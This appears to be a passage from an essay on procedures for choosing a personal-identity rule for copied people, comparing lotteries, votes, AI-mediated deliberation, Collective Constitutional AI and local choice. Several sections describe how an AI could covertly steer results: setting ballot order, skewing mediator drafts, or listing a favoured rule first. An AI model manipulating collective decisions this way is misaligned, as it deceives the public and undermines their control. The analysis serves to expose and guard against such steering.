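People who want to authorise a selection process in advance also have to decide which one. Suppose they choose a lottery, and a die thrown on live television picks the successor rule. The manager at Ana's bank adopts the rule because she expects the land registry to use it, which is also why she would have adopted a rule named by the AI. She would reason the same way after a vote or a citizens' assembly. Each of these procedures gets people to coordinate by making one rule stand out. The AI could do that by itself with less effort, so the procedures are worth the trouble only if they also do something else.

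The woman in the old body might ask whether she had as much say as anyone else, whether anybody gave her reasons, and whether somebody could have steered the result. The AI's bare proposal does badly on all three. Everyone else would also want to know how much time and effort a procedure takes and whether people will comply with the result. The proposal does well on both, since it takes almost no time or effort and people in experiments often followed even the result of a spinner.

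### Drawing lots

Stone (2008) recalls in *On Fair Lotteries* that James Watson and Francis Crick tossed a coin to decide whose name would come first on their DNA paper. People have said "Watson and Crick" ever since, so the toss started a convention, and neither man could complain that the other had put his own name first.

The usual argument for drawing lots is that when two people have equally strong claims to something only one of them can have, an equal chance is the closest substitute for an equal share. A draw also prevents irrelevant factors, such as who is richer or who knows the registrar, from affecting the outcome. People don't always welcome lotteries, and there was an outcry when Brighton and Hove, in England, used them to allocate school places.

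Stone (2009) argues in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability* that a just allocation among equal claims requires efficient outcomes, fair outcomes and fair treatment. Fair treatment depends only on the allocator's intentions. Two AIs might both choose the successor rule, one by drawing lots and the other to please its developer. The woman in the old body would lose the same house either way, but only the first AI would have treated her fairly.

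Intentions don't seem to be enough, though. An AI with no favourites might always name whichever rule comes first in the alphabet. That would be the original rule, so the copy would never have had a chance. Another AI might hope for the successor rule but still throw a fair die, and nobody would have much to complain about. Fair odds matter too, and they are easier to check than intentions. Whatever rule occurs to the AI, or features in a popular film, might be just as random as a public draw, but nobody could be sure, which is a good reason to prefer the draw.

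Whether a lottery is fair depends on which rules are on its list. If the list contains the original rule and the successor rule, the woman in the old body has a one-in-two chance of keeping her house. If somebody adds a third rule, identical to the original except that the copy keeps the clothes she wakes up in, the first woman's chance rises to two in three. The case for lotteries was based on people's equal claims, but giving every rule an equal chance does not always give every person an equal chance.

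### An expected 7 and a certain 7

In the unequal version of Ana's case, the woman in the old body and the copy get 10 and 4 under the original rule, 7 each under the shared rule, and 4 and 10 under the successor rule. An even draw between the original rule and the successor rule gives each woman an expected payoff of

½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7.

Adding the shared rule to the draw leaves each woman's average at 7, since (10 + 7 + 4)/3 = 7. The shared rule alone gives both women 7 for certain, so the draw has no advantage for them unless they enjoy gambling.

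If the women dislike risk, the draw can be worse for them than the shared rule. Suppose each woman values a payoff by its square root, so that going from 4 to 5 matters more to her than going from 9 to 10. The draw between the two unequal rules is then worth (√10 + √4)/2 = 2.58 to her, the same as a certain payoff of about 6.7. She should prefer the shared rule if quarrels over the shared house reduce each woman's payoff by 0.2, but the draw if they reduce it by 1.

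So a lottery is a second-best method, for things that people cannot share, such as a school place, since two children can't reasonably swap schools on alternate days. Ana's savings are easy to divide, her house is harder, and her marriage can't be divided at all unless her husband agrees. A lottery is not much use for the marriage either, because few husbands would accept a random choice of which woman they are married to.

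Some people doubt that a lottery adds anything even when sharing is impossible. If only the total payoff matters, tossing a coin is no better than picking the winner, because the total is 14 either way. LSE's *Fairness and risk attitudes* (2023) describes work by philosophers Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson on the common judgement that a planner should often use a lottery to decide which of two people receives a good. This judgement undermines economist John Harsanyi's famous argument for utilitarianism, and Bradley and Stefánsson ask which attitudes to risk and inequality are consistent with the judgement. Someone who thinks a coin toss is fairer than picking a winner can still think that sharing is better than both.

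A society could also hold a separate draw for each person who uses the machine. If 1,000 people make one copy each, a single national draw between the two unequal rules would leave either all 1,000 copies or all 1,000 people in old bodies with nothing. With separate draws, about 500 on each side would lose. Everyone's chances are the same in both cases, but separate draws would not create a class of people who lose because they are copies. The bank and the registry could also coordinate if both could look up the results. But "toss a coin for each pair" is a fourth identity rule, and somebody would have to select it. People in original bodies would probably vote against it, since they would risk their homes every time they used the machine.

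### A vote that goes round in circles

A vote gives people a say in which rule is chosen, while a lottery gives them only an equal chance. Having a say matters little if the rules are equally workable, because people would have no preferences to express. The vote would then be as arbitrary as a lottery and take months to organise. Voting makes more sense if people prefer different rules, but then there may be no clear winner.

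Suppose a society contains three groups of equal size. People in the first group are attached to their bodies, so they rank the original rule first, the shared rule second and the successor rule last. People in the second group hate to see any branch left with nothing, so they rank the shared rule first. They prefer the successor rule to the original rule because, if one branch must take everything, they want the copied person to choose which. People in the third group want every house to have one owner, preferably the one the copied person named, so they rank the successor rule first, the original rule second and the shared rule last.

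| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached to their bodies | Original | Shared | Successor |
| Against leaving anyone with nothing | Shared | Successor | Original |
| In favour of a single owner | Successor | Original | Shared |

Two out of three groups prefer the original rule to the shared rule, two prefer the shared rule to the successor rule, and two prefer the successor rule to the original rule, so each rule loses to one of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century that majority preferences could form a cycle like this.

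If the society votes on two rules first and then puts the winner against the third, the order of voting decides the result.

| First vote | Rule held back | Winner if people vote honestly | Winner if everyone thinks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original against shared | Successor | Successor | Shared |
| Shared against successor | Original | Original | Successor |
| Successor against original | Shared | Shared | Original |

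When people vote honestly, the rule held back until the second round always wins, but people who think ahead can change this. In the first row, those who are attached to their bodies can see that the original rule would win the first round and then lose to the successor rule, which they like least. If they vote for the shared rule in the first round instead, it wins and then beats the successor rule, so they get their second choice. Whoever sets the order can still get any of the three results by predicting how people will vote.

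An AI that only organised the ballot could therefore have as much power as one that named a rule, and people would be less likely to notice. Asking everyone to rank all three rules wouldn't solve the problem, because each rule is ranked first once, second once and third once. Any method that treats the rules alike would declare a tie, and the society would have to draw lots after all.

### Counting the copies

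The society also has to decide who can vote. Suppose that 10 out of 100 people favour rule X and the other 90 favour rule Y. Before the vote, each of the ten makes nine copies, who share their opinion, so there are now 100 branches in favour of X. If every branch can vote, X wins by 100 to 90, even though nobody has changed their mind.

The number of votes naturally depends on which branches count as the same person, which is what the vote is supposed to decide. Suppose ten people with ten branches each favor the shared rule, and 90 people without branches favor the original rule. Under the original rule, the copies are new people. If new adults can vote immediately, the shared rule wins by 100 to 90. Under the shared rule, each person's ten branches share one standing, so it would be reasonable to give them one vote between them. The original rule then wins by 90 to 10, so in this example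 the vote goes against whichever rule is in force when it is held.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) raise a similar problem, which is that conscious machine minds would be easy to duplicate, and ordinary democratic principles would hand political control to whichever minds multiplied fastest. The two expect that if humans could duplicate themselves exactly, countries would amend their constitutions so that elections didn't depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". For example, a person might have to share her vote with her copies. Each of the 100 branches would then have a tenth of a vote, and X would again lose by 10 to 90. X would lose whenever each branch had less than nine-tenths of a vote.

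In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either give up "one person, one vote" in its present form or regulate copying. They also suggest that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence. This makes it harder to justify giving copies less than a full vote, but they add that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. For example, limiting the political power of illegally made copies would remove a reason to make them.

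Sharing a vote seems fair on the day after the copying, when the ten women agree about everything. It seems much less fair thirty years later, when they may agree about very little and each still has a tenth of a vote. One compromise would be to give each copy a full vote after 18 years, as a child born on the day of the copying would get. The delay would also discourage people from making copies to win elections, since few would do so for an election that far away.

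None of this helps with the first vote on an identity rule. If the society votes before anyone uses the machine, the count is clear, but every voter is in an original body. If it votes afterward, people can make copies of themselves to win. A lottery avoids this difficulty because it has no electorate.

### Whether voting makes people comply

People might comply more readily with a rule they had voted for. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, tested this with 276 students at Brown University, who played in groups of four against changing partners. In each round, two players chose whether to cooperate. If both did, each earned 50 points, and if neither did, each earned 40. A player who refused while the other cooperated earned 60 and left the other with 10, so refusing always earned a player more. Over the first ten rounds, players cooperated only 18% of the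 time.

The groups then voted on a fine that would cut the 60 points to 48. With the fine, a player who was sure the other would cooperate no longer gained by refusing, which turned the game into a coordination problem. A computer decided at random whether to count a group's votes or to ignore them and impose its own decision, and the players learned which had happened. Dal Bó and colleagues could then compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether their group had chosen it.

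| How the player voted | Cooperated when the group chose the fine | Cooperated when the computer imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |

These figures are for the first round after the vote. Among those who wanted the fine, voting made a large difference. This is impressive because cooperation was still risky. If the other player cooperates with probability *s*, cooperating pays better when

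50*s* + 10(1 − *s*) > 48*s* + 40(1 − *s*), that is, when *s* > 30/32, or about 0.94.

Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that when a group chooses the new game, cooperation may become focal, meaning that it stands out. So a vote might strengthen salience as well as add something beyond it.

But the vote made no difference at first to players who had voted against the fine, and the woman in the old body would presumably be one of them. The evidence about these players is thin, since only 17 of them were in groups that had chosen the fine. They cooperated more in a few later rounds, partly because they kept meeting players who supported the fine. The bank manager and the registrar may not need a vote to encourage them, because in the simple matching game each should follow the named rule once the chance that the other will do so passes one third.

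Later evidence is mixed. *The Democracy Effect* reanalysed the 2010 results by a different method and confirmed them, but found no such effect in a new experiment where people's pay didn't depend on what others did. In *Is There a Dividend of Democracy*, Markussen and Tyran (2023) reviewed dozens of experiments on whether a rule works better when people choose it than when somebody imposes it. Many found that it does, but enough found no effect, or a negative one, that Markussen and Tyran decline to treat the benefit as an established regularity. In one study they describe, a vote improved the winners' behaviour and worsened the losers' by about as much. In another, the benefit was much greater in groups of two or four than in groups of ten, which suggests that it may be small in a society of millions.

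Fatas, Restrepo-Plaza and Banuri (2024) found in *A simple twist of fate* that people contributed about as much to a common fund under democratic arrangements as under random or other undemocratic ones. However, the democratic arrangements left citizens better off by limiting what policymakers kept for themselves. Even if voting on an identity rule makes nobody more obedient, it can give people some control over whoever proposes the rules, which may be a better argument for holding a vote.

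### Deliberation with an AI mediator

Deliberation requires people to give reasons, which a lottery or a vote does not. People explain what they want, listen to objections and may change their minds. This is difficult with more than a roomful of people. The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma between including everyone, treating them equally and having them think carefully. A referendum achieves inclusion and equality, while a small assembly achieves equality and careful thought.

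*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 participants and a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine. People in small groups each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election and gave the group the drafts that did best. The members ranked these drafts, wrote criticisms of the winner and then ranked revised versions. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

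Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups disagreed less after AI-mediated discussions, but not after unmediated ones. A citizens' assembly chosen to match the country's population produced similar results. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* explains that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and that the statements revised after criticism gave minorities more than proportional weight.

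These results are encouraging for a cheap, quick method, but 56% is a modest lead, and none of the participants had to live by the statement they endorsed. A statement can also win support without settling anything. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* warns that with large groups the system might produce short, bland statements that everybody can accept. For example, people would probably endorse "Every branch of a person deserves respect", but that wouldn't settle whom a bank should bill.

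The experiments used groups of up to five people. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* proposes including 1,000 people by seating them at 100 virtual tables of ten, then finding common ground at each table, among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. People could check the statements at every level. But if a tenth of the participants were copies and the organisers spread them evenly, each table would have one copy. If most tables left out the copies' concerns, those concerns might never reach the later rounds.

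The participants also never talked to one another directly, only through the machine. This can protect shy people and let those with unpopular opinions speak freely. But Ana's husband might write a better opinion after meeting both women than after reading a fair summary of what they want. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on.

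An AI mediator could steer people too. People may dislike all the drafts they have to choose from, even if the Habermas Machine's simulated election counts everyone's preferences fairly. Tessler and colleagues prevented exact repeats but took no other special steps to make the drafts represent different views. An AI could promote the successor rule by writing thirty attractive statements in favour of it and two clumsy ones against it. The Habermas Machine might also predict preferences less accurately for people who write in unusual ways. People could catch some of these mistakes if they could see and correct its predictions about them.

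### A public constitution for a chatbot

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, went further and put the public's choices into effect. Working at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public input into technology, they asked 1,002 American adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers turned the most widely accepted statements into a written constitution and trained a model on it. They trained a second model the same way on a constitution Anthropic had written.

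About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one emphasized objectivity and the needs of disabled people more. The model trained on the public constitution did as well as the model trained on the other one in tests of language and mathematics, and showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

Huang and colleagues' method of choosing statements is useful for choosing identity rules. They sorted participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion, estimated how likely a member of each group was to agree with a statement, and multiplied the two figures. The cut-off for selecting a statement was a product of about 0.72. Suppose a population has 90 people in original bodies and 10 copies, and 95% of the first group accept a rule but only 30% of the second do. Overall support is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%, enough to win a referendum easily.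 But the product is 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285, so the rule would fail. A rule that 86% of each group accepted would score 0.74 and pass, even though it had slightly less support overall.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI is still a kind of majority rule, since the principles most participants choose would govern. This seems right, but multiplying across groups reduces the problem if the minority forms a recognisable group. It doesn't protect someone whose objection nobody else shares, or copies who don't exist yet.

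The public also had less control than the numbers suggest. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, and removed or reworded others. For instance, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution could not give the model a way to do that. They kept 95 ideas to match the number they had counted in Anthropic's constitution. They explained these choices, and each seems reasonable, but different choices would have produced a different document. They also did not directly measure whether the model obeyed its new principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that this question was still open for models trained in this way. A society that drafted an identity rule together would similarly have to worry about whether its courts followed the rule.

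### Whether there is anything to deliberate about

If the identity rules really are equally workable, deliberating about them looks like a waste of time, much like convening a citizens' assembly to decide who should call back after a dropped call. Worse, deliberation might create a quarrel, because people who spend six weekends defending the shared rule may come to care about it and mind losing.

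This is a good objection to deliberating about which of several equal rules to pick, but somebody first has to establish that the rules are equal. The AI can't establish that just by studying them, because whether they are equal depends on what happens to people who live under them. Lenders know how debtors might exploit the successor rule, and husbands know whether they could bear to have two wives. Someone at the assembly might also suggest dividing the property, which wasn't on the list.

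If the assembly finds that the rules are not equal, it has prevented a mistake that a lottery would have made permanent. If it finds them equal, it can stop deliberating and throw a die. A deadline would be wise, because people can always ask for another hearing and an identity rule does no good until people adopt it.

Since a persuasive mediator might talk people out of valid complaints, the assembly should look for specific people who lose under each rule instead of relying on agreement among its members. The assembly can't consult any copies before someone has used the machine, but it could appoint advocates to speak for them. It could also make its first decision temporary, so that the first few hundred copies could testify before people planned their lives around the rule.

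### Letting people choose their own rules

Perhaps a society doesn't need a single rule. Ana could register the rule she wants for herself, and the bank and the registry would look it up and apply it, whatever her neighbour had chosen. This would solve much of the coordination problem, because the two institutions only have to agree about Ana. They would still have to share the convention of following whatever rule each person registers.

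The successor rule already works rather like this, and individual choice would have the same faults. Ana would decide for her husband, her lender and two women who don't exist yet. The lender could protect itself by requiring her to choose a rule before it lent her money, and her husband could ask for a say before they married, but the copy could do neither.

Communities could choose instead. Countries drive on different sides of the road without much trouble because few journeys cross a border. Suppose, as before, that matching is worth 10 and failing to match is worth 0. A fraction *d* of a woman's dealings are with people in her own town, other towns use other rules, and living by the rule she prefers is worth an extra *v* to her. Local choice gives her 10*d* + *v*, while a national rule that she doesn't prefer gives her 10. She is better off with local choice when

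*v* > 10(1 − *d*).

*v* has to exceed only 0.5 if 95% of her dealings are local, but 4 if 60% are. Local choice therefore suits a village better than a city whose banks lend all over the country.

Towns would also need to agree on what happens when people move. Otherwise a woman could own a house under one town's rule and have no claim to it under another's. They might agree to apply the rule of the place where the copying happened, much as countries often recognise marriages that were valid where the couple married. This would stop a debtor from escaping a loan by moving after the copying, but not from travelling to a town with a more lenient rule to be copied.

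The main advantage of local choice is that people could compare the results. A child who grew up under the successor rule could visit a town that shared everything. Also, no single announcement by an AI would settle the matter everywhere. Markussen and Tyran mention that experiments in which people can move between groups with different rules tend to find benefits from choosing. However, the surgeon's fifty copies would wake up without the money to move.

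### An AI that only lists the options

An AI could do less than any of these procedures require by publishing the three workable rules with a fair account of who gains and loses under each, and recommending none of them. This would give people reasons and leave the choice to them, but it wouldn't get them to coordinate. The bank manager would still have to guess which of the three rules the registry would use.

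The order of the list might also determine the rule by accident. Suppose 40% of people pick the top rule because it is at the top, and 30% pick each of the other two. That small lead makes the top rule the best choice for everyone else, so the lead grows. An AI that understood this could promote a rule by listing it first, without appearing to propose any. To avoid this, the AI could show each person the rules in a different random order, so that no rule is first for everybody, and tell everyone that it is doing so.

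People should be able to add rules the AI left out before the selection, perhaps by collecting a certain number of signatures. They would also need a way to remove near-duplicates, so that no one could tilt a lottery by proposing several slightly different versions of the original rule.

### Dividing up the work

| Procedure | Equal say | Reasons given | Resistance to steering | Cost | Likely compliance |
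|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI names a rule | None | None | Poor | Very low | High, if people expect others to follow |
| Lottery | Equal chance only | None | Good, apart from the list | Low | Probably high |
| Vote | Yes, once people agree who votes | Optional | Depends on the order and the electorate | Moderate | Perhaps higher among the winners |
| Deliberation | For those who take part | Yes | Depends on the mediator | High, but AI may reduce it | Little direct evidence |
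| Local choice | More, for those who can move | Optional | Good | High where people often deal across borders | Probably high within each place |
| AI only lists rules | Left open | Yes | Depends on the list and its order | Very low | None until something selects a rule |

The ratings are rough, but they suggest that a society could use different procedures for different parts of the selection. An AI could draft the list of rules and an assembly could correct it. People could then vote on whether each rule was acceptable, and a rule would need a minimum level of support in every group it affected. Because people would judge each rule separately instead of choosing between pairs, this would avoid the cycle. A public draw could then pick one of the rules that passed. The whole process would take perhaps a year, and the question of how many votes copies should have would come up again in the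 vote.

There might be few rules left to draw from. In the unequal version of Ana's case, each woman would probably reject the rule that gave her 4 and the other woman 10. That would leave only the shared rule, so they wouldn't need a die or an AI to choose.
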